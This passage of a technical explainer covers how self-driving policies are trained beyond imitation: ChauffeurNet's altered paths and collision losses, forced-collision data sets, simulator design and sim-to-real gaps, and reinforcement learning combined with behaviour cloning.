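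In training, each altered example counts one tenth as much as a real one. With a higher weight, the policy might have learned to drive in this disturbed way.

### Penalties for collisions and for leaving the road

An altered path that hits a parked car is useful only if training penalizes it. The collision loss does this by multiplying the self-driving car's predicted outline by the space other road users occupy and averaging over the image.

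The table shows this calculation for an invented one-way street with only twelve large cells. The first number in each cell is the network's prediction for its own car, and the second shows whether the parked car, which sticks out into the lane, covers that cell.

| | Left sidewalk | Left half of lane | Right half of lane | Parking strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the parked car | 0 × 0 | 0.2 × 0 | 0.1 × 0 | 0 × 0 |
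| Level with the parked car | 0.1 × 0 | 0.9 × 0 | 0.6 × 1 | 0 × 1 |
| Before the parked car | 0 × 0 | 0.8 × 0 | 0.5 × 0 | 0 × 0 |

Only one product is above zero, at 0.6, so the loss is 0.6 divided by 12, or 0.05. If training lowers that product to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.008. The network uses many of the same weights to predict the car's outline and its path, so adjusting them to reduce this loss also changes where it plans to drive.

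The off-road loss works the same way, except that the second number is 1 wherever there is no road. Here the left sidewalk is the only such area, and the 0.1 in that column gives a loss of about 0.008. Moving the whole predicted outline one column to the left would reduce the collision loss to zero but raise the off-road loss to 0.16. Together, the two losses favour a small correction within the lane.

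Both losses are based on area, which is a poor measure of harm. At 20 centimetres per pixel, a parked car of the size above fills 216 pixels and a pedestrian might fill nine. At full overlap, the penalty for hitting the car would then be 24 times the penalty for hitting the pedestrian.

Without altered paths, the collision loss would soon have nothing to correct, because the network's predicted outline no longer overlaps anyone once it plans close to what the recorded drivers did. The altered paths keep producing overlaps throughout training.

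Altered paths also create a conflict in training. When an altered path clips a parked car, the imitation losses push the network towards that path while the collision loss pushes it away. Bansal and colleagues tried two solutions. The first halves the weight of the imitation losses in every example. The second, which they call imitation dropout, switches those losses off in a random half of the examples, leaving only the other penalties. One of these penalties keeps the car on the shape of the example path but leaves its speed free.

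### Hiding the car's past

Because the network was given the car's own past positions, it was prone to the copycat problem. Near a stop sign, a recorded driver has usually begun to slow down, so the network can learn to continue the slowdown without using the sign. When that network drives the car, it never stops because there is no earlier slowdown to continue.

Bansal and colleagues hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples, leaving only the present one. To predict a stop in those examples, the network had to use something else in the picture, such as a stop sign.

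The researchers later tested the finished policy in 20 simulated scenes with the stop signs drawn and 20 without, and ran a similar test with other vehicles. The policy responded correctly every time, which is good evidence that it used the signs and the vehicles. The tests do not show how much hiding the past contributed, because every version they compared included it.

### What each change added

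Bansal and colleagues trained five versions of their model and let each drive in closed loop in a simulator, on three tests with 20 variations each. In the first test, the car had to pass a parked car. In the second, it started off-centre and at an angle before a curve and had to recover. In the third, it approached a slower car and had to slow down behind it.

| Training | Parked car: passed / hit / stuck | Recovered before the curve | Slower car: slowed / hit / stuck |
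|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20% / 50% / 30% | 0% | 75% / 0% / 25% |
| With altered paths | 55% / 45% / 0% | 50% | 95% / 5% / 0% |
| With altered paths and penalties | 40% / 60% / 0% | 50% | 95% / 5% / 0% |
| The same, imitation at half weight | 55% / 45% / 0% | 100% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| The same, imitation dropout instead | 90% / 10% / 0% | 100% | 85% / 5% / 10% |

After training on altered paths, the car no longer got stuck behind the parked car, but it still hit the parked car in nine of the 20 runs, compared with ten before. Adding the penalties raised the number of collisions to 12. Only imitation dropout cut it sharply, to two. This is probably because imitation conflicted with the penalties, and dropout let the model learn from the penalties without imitation in some examples.

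Bansal and colleagues point out that even a perfect driver might not have passed every parked car, since in some runs the car approached too fast to get around it. The 20 parked-car runs also covered only four places, each at five starting speeds, so a difference of two or three collisions means little. The drop from nine or more to two is less likely to be due to chance. No version combined the penalties with unaltered recordings, so the experiment cannot show how much of the final result depended on the altered paths.

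With imitation dropout, however, the final policy did worse behind the slower car than the version that gave imitation half weight. In the two runs with the greatest difference in speed, the final policy tried to go round the slower car and grazed the left edge of the road.

The imitation-only version drove much worse than the final version, but it did better in an open-loop test, staying closer to the human drivers' paths on 10,000 recorded examples.

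Waymo also tested the final policy in a real car, using it in place of the usual planner in a Chrysler Pacifica minivan on a private test track. Bansal and colleagues' published videos of these drives show curves, stop signs and turns, so the evidence about parked cars comes from simulation. Waymo's cars on public roads used a different planner at the time, which combined machine learning with explicit reasoning about many possible actions. Bansal and colleagues wrote that their policy was not yet fully competitive with such planners.

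### Recovery without a collision penalty

A later experiment helps separate the effect of practice at recovering from the effect of collision penalties. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), in *Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in Generic Urban Scenarios*, recorded a program driving in the CARLA simulator. Every eight seconds they disturbed its controls for one second. They deleted the disturbed second and kept the program's recovery, so their policy learned from a recovery the program had driven in the simulator, whereas ChauffeurNet used a fitted curve.

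When trained without these disturbances, their policy got through an intersection in 16 percent of 50 trials and a roundabout in 12 percent. With them, the rates rose to 96 and 84 percent. The average distance between collisions grew from 0.81 to 3.95 kilometres in the town used for training, and from 0.44 to 4.53 kilometres in a new one.

This is a much larger drop in collisions than altered paths alone brought in the ChauffeurNet test, probably because the two policies were failing in different ways. Without the disturbances, the policy of Chen and colleagues left its lane about every 300 metres, and a car that cannot stay in its lane will hit things beside it. Practice at recovering fixes lane-keeping, but it helps much less when a car is in its lane and has to get round an obstacle.

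One of Chen and colleagues' remaining failures supports this reading. Their car hit a fence at a small roundabout, and they explain that their model had "no concept of collision". They suggest reinforcement learning with a penalty for hitting obstacles, whereas Bansal and colleagues had added a penalty without using reinforcement learning.

### Where altered recordings stop helping

ChauffeurNet's altered paths, like side cameras, mostly cover errors of position and angle. A model learns little about late braking from them, since shifting a car half a metre forwards puts it only about 0.04 seconds ahead at 30 mph.

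The method also depends on the simplified top-down scene, because moving the car in raw sensor data would require producing a new camera image. But the scene reached only 40 metres to each side, which limited what the policy could do. A car crossing at 45 mph covers that distance in two seconds, leaving little time for a driver joining a main road. Bansal and colleagues list merging at T-junctions and turning from fast roads among the policy's weaknesses.

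A wider view would not have solved merging, because other road users in the altered examples keep following their recorded paths. When a real driver edges into a gap, the car behind makes room or closes up and the merging driver has to respond, but the altered recordings don't contain this exchange. Bansal and colleagues thought merging and similar situations might require a good deal of trial and error through reinforcement learning. Waymo said it had not done this yet because reinforcement learning requires accurate models of how other drivers, pedestrians and cyclists behave. The company suggested that ChauffeurNet itself could help provide them.

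### Forced collisions in newer training data

Developers still add collisions to recordings, but they now use them differently. *SimLingo* (2025), a driving model that uses only cameras, came with a tool that calculates alternative paths from recorded data. In one mode, the tool plans a path into an object that is within 15 metres of the route and at least 3 metres ahead.

This tool inspired a much larger data set from Bosch Research. In *Judge, Then Drive*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made roughly ten altered paths for each of about 1.06 million moments of expert driving, or 10.9 million paths in total. About 74 percent of them change only the car's speed, which covers the late braking missing from ChauffeurNet's data. Another 9 percent force the car into a neighbouring lane, a parking lane or a sidewalk. The remaining 16 percent, about 1.8 million paths, force a collision.

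To build a forced collision, the software picks an object and a moment, then calculates the speed at which the car will reach the object at that moment:

crash speed = (distance to the object − allowance for the size of both) / time available

For a pedestrian 25 metres away, with an allowance of 3 metres and a time of 2 seconds, the crash speed is (25 − 3) / 2 = 11 metres per second, or about 25 mph. The software bends the route to pass through the pedestrian's position and simulates the car driving along it at that speed. Other road users repeat their recorded movements, as in ChauffeurNet.

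ChauffeurNet was trained partly to imitate altered paths, which caused the conflict with the collision loss. Yang and colleagues avoid this by using altered paths only as plans for the model to correct. Their model first proposes a path from a camera image, the car's speed and a target point. It then generates a short assessment that marks each of six risks, such as a collision or a red light, as true or false, and outputs a corrected path. During training, the model is given a path that leads into the pedestrian, and the right answer is "collision risk: true" followed by the expert's path. The recorded camera image is still correct because only the plan has changed, not the car's position.

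The measured benefit of the altered paths is small. Yang and colleagues tested the model in CARLA on 220 routes of about 150 metres each. It successfully completed 70.6 percent of them with no correction step, and 72.27 percent with a correction step trained on the model's own first attempts and some expert paths. When the altered paths were added to that training, it completed 73.33 percent, or about two more routes. This version also trained on twice as many examples per round, which may account for part of the gain.

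The success rate does not separate collisions from other failures, but the results by type of situation give some idea of where the full model improved on SimLingo. Its success rate was 76 percent in overtaking, compared with 57 percent for SimLingo, and 61 percent in merging, compared with 54 percent. Both models succeeded in 88 percent of emergency braking cases, so the 1.8 million forced collisions brought no visible advantage in the situation they most resemble.

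## Building a simulator to train in

Altered recordings can put the car in the wrong place, but the traffic around it still moves as it did in the original recording. A simulator lets the policy carry out its plan for many seconds and respond to the results. To build one, a developer has to decide what input the policy receives, how other road users move and how the car responds to steering and braking.

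The easiest view to produce is the kind ChauffeurNet used, a map with a box for every road user. A policy that works from cameras needs images, and may also need readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The developer can draw the images with a game engine (as CARLA does), rebuild them from recordings, or generate them with a world model, which learns to predict what the car would sense next, given its actions. Chitta and colleagues also list latent world models, which predict a compact internal description of the next moment instead of an image.

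Other road users can repeat their recorded movements (log replay), follow written rules, or use their own policy learned from recordings.

The simplest physics models treat the car as an object that turns and slows exactly as commanded. Better models add tyre grip and steering delays, which can affect whether the car avoids a collision. The alert driver in the parked-van scene needed 12.8 metres of braking to stop. On a wet road, the same car may slow at only 5 metres per second squared and need 18 metres. A policy trained only on simulated dry roads would start braking about five metres too late in the wet.

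| Part | Type | Speed | Realism | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View | Object boxes | Up to tens of thousands of times real time | Exact positions, no appearance | The policy gets no practice with detection errors |
| View | Game engine | Around real time | Artificial look, consistent from every angle | Perception learns from images unlike real ones |
| View | Rebuilt recording | Often faster than real time | Nearly photographic on the recorded path | Blur and holes away from that path |
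| View | Generative world model | Around real time on a top-end processor | Convincing video, even of unrecorded scenes | Objects change or drift over time |
| Traffic | Log replay | Almost no computing | Real movements, no reactions | False collisions |
| Traffic | Written rules | Very little computing | Reactions, but always orderly ones | Drivers are too predictable |
| Traffic | Learned from recordings | One network calculation per step | Closest to ordinary driving | Drift and shortcuts, as in any cloned policy |
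| Physics | Simple formula | Almost no computing | Good in gentle driving | Wrong stopping distances |
| Physics | Detailed vehicle model | Slower | Good if measured on the real car | Wrong settings for a particular car |

### A false collision in log replay

Suppose the policy is driving at 15 metres per second (34 mph) and brakes at 3 metres per second squared for a hazard ahead. The human driver in the recording did not brake at this point, so the car 20 metres behind kept its speed, and in log replay it still does. After t seconds the gap between them is

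gap = 20 − ½ · 3 · t²

The gap reaches zero after about 3.7 seconds. By then the policy's car has slowed to 4 metres per second, and the follower hits it at a closing speed of about 24 mph. A real driver would have prevented this by braking. A follower that brakes equally hard after a one-second delay loses 15 metres of the gap and stops 5 metres behind.

If the simulator registers a false rear-end collision when the policy correctly brakes, training penalizes the braking, and the policy can learn not to brake when someone is close behind. A developer can ignore all impacts from the rear, but that removes a reason for the policy to avoid unnecessary braking, which causes real rear-end crashes.

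False collisions may also affect published results. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* compares two policies on 574 rebuilt scenes in AlpaSim. Alpamayo 1.5 collided in 6.9 percent of runs, and in 5.3 percent of runs the collision was at the rear. A smaller policy built from NVIDIA's world model collided in 4.2 percent, with 3.0 percent at the rear. Most of the improvement is therefore in rear collisions, which log replay can produce by itself. In the 2026 AlpaSim challenge that *Lao Siji* entered, other road users still moved as recorded. If they also did so in NVIDIA's comparison, an unknown share of the collisions in both totals is false.

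Companies that run robotaxis have the same complaint about replay. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares it to stepping into a video in which the traffic doesn't react to what the car does. Baidu's chief architect says in Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test for Level 4 Autonomous* (2026) that if new software changes lanes a second earlier than the old version did, the surrounding cars still follow their recorded paths and the test result is worthless. Both companies were promoting their own replacements for replay, but the arithmetic above supports their complaint.

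### Traffic that reacts

The best-known set of written rules is the Intelligent Driver Model, which the traffic physicists Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It calculates how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind another car:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + v · Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ is the driver's preferred speed, s is the gap to the car ahead and Δv is how fast that gap is closing. The desired gap s* is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance covered in a time T and an extra distance that depends on the closing speed. The constants a and b are the driver's normal acceleration and comfortable braking.

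For the follower in the example, we use a = 1.5, b = 2, v₀ = 20, s₀ = 2 and T = 1. If it keeps its speed for the first second, the gap shrinks to 18.5 metres and is closing at 3 metres per second. The desired gap is now 30 metres, so the formula gives braking of about 2.9 metres per second squared. In the rest of the calculation, the follower never brakes much harder than that, and it stops about two metres behind the car in front, so the false collision no longer occurs.

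But the model only covers following a car in a lane, so the simulator needs separate rules for pedestrians and cyclists. The model's drivers are also never distracted and always brake for a car that cuts in, so a policy trained among them may learn to push into gaps that a real driver would close.

Learned road users can copy more of this variety. *Autonomy 2.0* (2021) argued that a simulator should itself be built from recordings, because every log can then become a reactive scene and realism grows with the number of logs. However, these simulated drivers are cloned policies trained on few examples of what people do when another car is about to hit them. Their behaviour is therefore least reliable in near-collisions, where the policy being trained most needs it to be realistic.

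### Rebuilding a recorded street

For camera images, many developers now rebuild real streets with a method called 3D Gaussian splatting. The software represents a scene as a very large number of soft, partly transparent blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. To draw a pixel, it sorts the blobs along the line of sight from front to back and blends them:

pixel = Σ cᵢ · αᵢ · (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

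The colour of blob i is cᵢ and its opacity is αᵢ. Suppose a parked van's dark blob has brightness 0.2 and opacity 0.7, and a solid white wall behind it has brightness 0.9. The pixel then has brightness 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. If the camera recorded 0.2 there, the software makes the van's blob more opaque. It repeats such corrections over all the recorded images until its drawings match them.

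The match holds only near the places where the car filmed. If the software puts a blob 10 metres ahead when the real object is 12 metres ahead, the blob can look right from the recorded path, but from two metres to the side it covers a point 40 centimetres away from the true one. Surfaces the camera never saw, such as the far side of the van, have no blobs at all. The OmniDreams report lists the resulting flaws as blur, missing content, ghosting and floating shapes. They get worse as the policy strays from the recorded path, which is when it most needs to practise recovering.

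Open-loop tests, which stay on the recorded path, can miss this. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that three end-to-end policies had very similar open-loop results on recorded and rebuilt images, and takes this as evidence that the rebuilt images are faithful. But in closed loop, the error of the one policy plotted grew quickly at longer time horizons. The open-loop tests checked only views close to those the camera recorded.

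Other cars are also a problem because the camera usually recorded them from only one side. *RECAST* (2026) uses a generative model to make a complete car from a single recorded image, so that the simulated car can turn or the policy can drive around it. The researchers trained the model on 12,248 vehicles and tried the method in nine Waymo scenes. NVIDIA has also retrained OmniDreams to repair damaged images. Both methods fill the gaps with plausible guesses, and neither can recover a real pedestrian whom the camera did not record.

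A policy can learn to steer using flaws in the simulated images. The company comma.ai, which makes openpilot, first trained with a simpler method that moves the pixels of a recorded image to a new viewpoint using an estimate of their depth. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the new viewpoint had to stay within about four metres of the original, and that the distortions depended on the direction and distance of the shift. The policy used these distortions as a cue for how to steer, but the cue would be missing on real roads. To counter this, the company added noise inside the network, which limited the information it could pass on from each image to roughly 700 bits.

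### Generating the view with a world model

A generative world model does not need a recording of every viewpoint. OmniDreams shows how developers train and run one.

NVIDIA started with Cosmos, its general video model, and continued training it on 16,600 hours of driving footage and then on 4,944 hours with labelled lanes and road users. In each training step, the software mixes a real video x with random noise ε:

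xₜ = (1 − t) · x + t · ε

The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the video to the noise. To generate a video, it starts with pure noise and moves the opposite way.

Four inputs control the generated images: a starting image, a text description of weather and light, a line drawing of lanes and boxes, and a memory of recent frames. When the policy steers left, the simulator redraws the lanes and boxes from the new position, and the world model generates a realistic image from them. The other road users' paths are fixed in advance. If they come from a recording, the simulation is still log replay and can produce the same false collision from behind, even though the images are photorealistic.

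Keeping the video consistent is hard because each new frame builds on generated ones, so small errors accumulate, as they do in a cloned policy. NVIDIA's remedy resembles DAgger. During training, the model continues from its own imperfect frames, and the training procedure corrects the whole resulting video to look more like real video. This helps, but quality still declines as the video goes on. NVIDIA measured the statistical distance between generated and real video, where lower is better, and its best version scored 95.5 over the first five seconds and 268.4 between seconds 15 and 20.

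The single-camera version's memory holds only the starting image and the last 24 frames, or 0.8 seconds. If a lorry hides a cyclist for two seconds, the box keeps the cyclist in the right place, but the model may generate someone who looks different once the lorry has passed.

Generating frames in batches also delays the policy's reactions. OmniDreams produces 8 frames at a time with one camera and 16 with four, and in AlpaSim the car can't change its planned path until the next batch. At 30 frames a second and 30 mph, the car travels about 3.6 metres per batch with one camera and about 7 with four. If a policy brakes late in such a simulator, this delay may be the cause.

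### What the companies have published

In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images, since its cars use both. Waymo argues that a model trained only on its own fleet's driving cannot depict things the fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant.

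Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can change how the car drives, for instance to test whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can rearrange the road, the signals and the other road users. They can also describe in words a different time of day, different weather or a whole new scene. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded there. Waymo says the model's images stay consistent on new routes where Gaussian splats break down, and that a variant that needs less computation can run longer scenes.

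None of these statements comes with a measurement, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios its cars* notes that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo could supply some fairly easily, for example by generating a street its cars have driven, running its software on the recorded and generated versions, and publishing how often the decisions agree. The elephant scene is harder to check because there is no real lidar recording of an elephant on a road to compare it with, and such rare scenes are the main reason for having the model.

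Wayve has published more of its design, but there is similarly little independent evidence. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model that generates the views of several cameras together. It can create a scene from nothing, continue a few seconds of past video or replace part of a scene. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion adjustable weights, twice as many as GAIA-2, and ten times the training data. EVMagz reports that simulated performance came closer to road results in early internal tests, and that Wayve and the University of Warwick are studying whether such models can be used in formal safety evaluation. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, described a similar learned simulator in a talk in October 2025, but clips in a talk are not enough to establish how well a policy trained there would drive.

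The small company comma.ai has published the most useful evidence of the four, because Goff and colleagues compare policies trained in different ways and report on customers' cars. Their world model is cruder than the others. It learned from up to 400,000 one-minute clips, about 6,700 hours, and generates images of 128 by 256 pixels five times a second.

The model also receives one second of video from later in the recording. From any position the policy has drifted into, the model works out a path back to where the recorded car was at that later moment, and the policy learns to follow it. These paths provide the labels that DAgger needs without a human expert. An odd side effect is that a simulated traffic light may turn green because the recorded driver later drove on.

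| Test | Cloned from recordings | Trained with shifted images | Trained in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled in the lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open-loop path error | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| Share of distance that users drove with the system on | – | 48.1% | 52.5% |

The first two rows come from MetaDrive, a separate simulator, so the policies could not pass by exploiting flaws in the one they had trained in. The last row covers 500 users over about two months. The policy that drives worst again has the lowest open-loop error. The policies only steered, while a conventional cruise control with radar handled speed, so the experiment provides no evidence that a policy can learn to brake for a pedestrian this way. The share of distance driven with the system on also measures how willing people were to use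 it, which is only loosely related to safety.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning inside the company's world model made a policy safer and more efficient than existing ones. The test scenes were new, but the same world model generated them, so any flaw in it that the policy had learned to exploit would also have helped the policy in the test.

### When boxes are enough

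General Motors also has a video world model, but it does much of its reinforcement learning in Boxworld, which is far simpler. *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* (Snyder, 2026) describes Boxworld as the abstract mode of GM Gym, a simulator that also has a detailed mode. Boxworld models positions, speeds and traffic rules but leaves out details like puddles and potholes. GM says it runs 50,000 times faster than real time and covers 1,000 kilometres per second on one graphics processor, which is consistent if the simulated cars average 72 km/h. Apple's Gigaflow, another abstract simulator, reaches a similar speed.

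OmniDreams generates 68 frames a second for one camera on one processor, or 2.3 times real time. With four cameras on one processor, it generates 12 frames a second, which is slower than real time. At 30 mph with one camera, it simulates about 30 metres of driving per second, compared with GM's 1,000 kilometres. When trial and error needs billions of attempts, this difference in speed determines how much training a developer can afford.

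Low detail is enough when the right action depends mainly on where everyone is and how fast they are moving. Snyder gives merging and crossing an intersection as examples. More detail is needed when the car has to react to something the boxes omit, such as a pedestrian looking at a phone or a wet patch before a crossing. Exact boxes also leave out the delays of real perception. If the real cameras take 0.3 seconds longer to detect a pedestrian than the simulator did, a car at 30 mph travels another four metres in that time. Developers can reduce this problem by randomly delaying, shifting or deleting boxes during training.

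The policy intended for the car still has to learn to drive from sensors. To teach it, GM runs both modes at once. A policy trained in Boxworld acts as the teacher, while the car's policy, the student, sees the detailed version of the same scene and learns to choose the same action. According to Snyder, 30 minutes of this can teach what took 12 hours of reinforcement learning. The time saved is plausible, but GM reports no crash or intervention rates for the resulting policy. The weakness that Nguyen and colleagues found in CARLA could also occur here if the teacher's boxes include road users the student cannot see.

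### Measuring the sim-to-real gap

Waabi proposes judging a simulator by whether the driving system behaves in it as it would on the road in the same situation. This is a better standard than visual realism, which a simulator does not need. Checking whether a simulator meets it requires running the system through the same situation in the simulator and on the road.

Few studies thoroughly check how well a simulator matches reality. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They note that a simulator that is too easy creates false confidence, while one with faults of its own creates false alarms. Only 61 of the studies, about a quarter, used more than one of four kinds of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. So even when a study shows that simulated images look right,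 it often provides little evidence about whether the car would crash in the same places in reality.

Both harms occurred in an academic experiment with matched real and simulated runs. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in a simulated copy. They also tried two mixtures, in which the real car moved but received either simulated sensor data or real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or outside the lane.

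| System and track | Real | Simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car and sensors, virtual obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, harder track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

On the harder track, a developer relying on the simulator would have rejected the system that worked and approved the one that failed half the time. The researchers traced the modular system's failures to perception. When they gave it the obstacles' exact positions, it completed all eight real runs.

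The simulator also got the car's physics wrong. The real car's turning radius was 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right, while the simulated car's was about 0.98 metres both ways. The tests used few runs and a toy-sized car, so the failure rates do not carry over to road cars, but they show that a simulator can be wrong in both directions on the same track.

Results for full-size cars are more encouraging, though on milder measures. *Sim2Val* (2025) took events from road tests of an end-to-end policy, replayed two seconds of each and let the simulator continue in closed loop for eight more. Lane-keeping and distance to the nearest road user in the simulator correlated strongly with the real outcome.

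When simulated and real results have a correlation ρ, developers can combine a few real runs with many simulated ones. Unlimited simulated runs can reduce the variance of the estimate to 1 − ρ² of its original value. For one group of intersection scenes in nuPlan, ρ² was 0.568, which would cut the number of expensive runs needed for the same precision by a factor of about 2.3. The benefit is much less certain for collisions, because a small set of real runs may contain none. This uncertainty also limits how far simulation can support a decision to release a system.

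A simulator can also rank policies in the wrong order. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) calls this a performance flip and recommends testing for it. The paper treats timing as a separate source of error, alongside physics and sensing. If a busy computer delays a decision by a tenth of a second, a car going 30 mph travels another 1.3 metres before acting on it.

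### Narrowing the gap

One common remedy is to vary the simulator instead of trying to make it perfect. If the available braking changes at random between 5 and 8 metres per second squared from run to run, the policy has to learn to drive in a way that works across the range. This makes it somewhat more cautious than necessary on dry roads, unless it can estimate the available grip. Goff and colleagues varied the steering response and simulated effects such as wind.

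Adding virtual obstacles to real sensor data came closest to reality in the model-car experiment. But this method requires a real car on a closed track, so it is better suited to checking a trained policy than to training one over millions of attempts.

Random variation helps only if its range includes the real value. The model car's left-turn radius was about 80 percent larger than the simulated one, so varying the simulated radius by 20 percent either way would not have covered the real value. Someone had to drive the real car in a circle and measure the radius.

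## Trial and error in simulation combined with human data

Simulator training usually starts from a policy that has already learned to drive by behaviour cloning. Many developers continue the cloning during this training so that the policy keeps driving like a human.

### One round of reinforcement learning

NVIDIA's *AlpaGym*, open-source software released in 2026, trains policies in AlpaSim, the company's simulator of rebuilt streets. It works in rounds:

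1. AlpaSim sends the policy camera images, the car's own motion and the route. The policy returns a planned path, AlpaSim moves the car, and this repeats until the run ends.
2. The software calculates a reward for the finished run.
3. It adjusts the policy's weights so that actions from good runs become more likely and actions from bad runs less likely.
4. It copies the new weights to the computers that run the simulations.

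NVIDIA suggests starting with a simple reward that adds the car's progress, subtracts 10 for a collision and 5 for leaving the road, and subtracts 0.01 times the distance from the recorded path. The table applies this reward to four invented runs of a scene like the one with the parked van. Progress is the share of the recorded driver's distance that the car covered.

| Run | Progress | Distance from recording | Reward | Score within the group |
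|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops slightly earlier than the human did | 0.9 | 1 m | 0.89 | +0.95 |
| Stops much too early | 0.5 | 6 m | 0.44 | +0.84 |
| Swerves off the road | 1.0 | 4 m | −4.04 | −0.28 |
| Hits the pedestrian | 1.0 | 3 m | −9.03 | −1.52 |

The last column shows scores from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), AlpaGym's default algorithm. GRPO usually scores each run by subtracting the group's average reward (here −2.94) from the run's reward and dividing by the standard deviation (here 4.01). Training then makes the actions in runs with positive scores more likely. Stopping much too early scores almost as well as stopping sensibly, because the crash's reward is so far below both. Once the policy rarely crashes, the difference between 0.89 and 0.44 matters more and training starts to favour progress. If every run of a scene earns the same reward, all the scores are zero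 and the policy learns nothing from that scene.

Another common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a critic, here a network that estimates the future reward from each situation. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected. It also limits each update, because runs driven by the old policy are poor evidence of how a very different policy would perform. *AXE* sets this limit at 10 percent. For example, if a better-than-expected action had a probability of 0.20, raising it above 0.22 in one update brings no further benefit in training.

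### Why training starts from a cloned policy

A policy that starts with random weights almost never completes a run. *AXE* uses two decisions a second, so a ten-second run takes 20 decisions. If half of the policy's decisions are bad and any bad one ends the run, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. A cloned policy that decides well 95 percent of the time completes about 36 percent of its runs, which gives training both successes and failures to compare.

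Cloning also covers the many parts of driving that a simple reward leaves out, such as how people take turns at a narrow gap. It also reduces the number of attempts needed in simulation, which take a lot of computing time when the simulator has to draw camera images. In *AXE*, 30,894 runs took 34.5 hours on eight top-end processors, or about 32 processor-seconds per run. Starting without human data is more practical in the much faster simulators that developers use for self-play.

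*AXE* shows that a developer may need to change little of a cloned policy. Its developers, at KAIST in South Korea, kept all 48.3 million weights of the cloned policy fixed and trained 0.54 million added ones, plus a critic. They penalized the policy for departing from the cloned policy's choices. The earlier runs covered all 2,202 available scenes, including 441 that the team had set aside for validation. The last 4,470 runs used only the 894 scenes with both successes and failures. The developers don't report collision rates before and after this training, so its effect on safety is unknown.

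Starting from a cloned policy also limits what the system can learn. The *AXE* policy chooses from 8,192 fixed paths taken from recorded driving, so it cannot make a tight U-turn however much it trains.

### Waymo's combined objective

The founding large study of this approach came from Waymo and Google. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving by expert drivers in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their policy received the positions of other road users, the map, the traffic lights and the route, but no camera images. They trained it to maximise a sum of two terms:

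E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ · E[log π(a | s)]

The first term is the expected discounted reward when the policy drives in simulation. The second is the behaviour-cloning objective, averaged over the recorded moments and weighted by λ. Both terms guide the policy in situations that resemble the recordings, but in unfamiliar situations the cloning term provides little guidance and the policy has to rely on the reward. In practice, Lu and colleagues alternated between the two, with eight reward updates for each cloning update. They call the method BC-SAC, after behaviour cloning and soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

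The reward has only two parts:

collision reward = min(d − 1, 0)

off-road reward = −1 − e, limited to between −2 and 0

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and e is the distance to the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. A car that passes 0.4 metres from another gets a collision reward of 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 at that moment. The reward is zero at 1.2 metres and −1 at contact. Because the penalty starts before any collision, a narrow miss gets a lower reward than a comfortable one. In a smaller experiment, this graded reward led to fewer failures than a plain −1 for each collision or departure from the road.

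Suppose the same car has the road edge 0.7 metres away on its other side. The off-road reward is −1 + 0.7 = −0.3, which brings the total to −0.9. If the car moves 0.1 metres towards the edge, the two rewards become −0.5 and −0.4, and the total stays at −0.9. In a gap this narrow, the reward does not determine the car's position, so the cloning term can place the car where a human driver would.

Neither part of the reward encourages the car to make progress. A car that stops in an empty lane earns zero, the highest possible reward, so only the cloning term trains it to keep moving.

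Lu and colleagues also discounted future rewards steeply, by a factor of 0.92 per step. If the policy acts 15 times a second, the data's sampling rate, a collision two seconds later counts for only about 8 percent of its full penalty. The policy can learn to steer away from a nearby car, but it gets only a weak signal to slow down well before a parked van.

### Results on hard and ordinary scenes

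Lu and colleagues compared the combination with plain behaviour cloning, reinforcement learning alone, and closed-loop imitation. In closed-loop imitation, the policy drives in simulation and a second network learns to tell its driving from recorded human driving. The policy improves by becoming harder to tell apart from the human drivers, with no explicit penalty for collisions.

All four methods did best when trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes, which a classifier picked out. The table gives the share of test segments in which the car hit something or left the road, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the distance the car covered along the route as a share of the human driver's.

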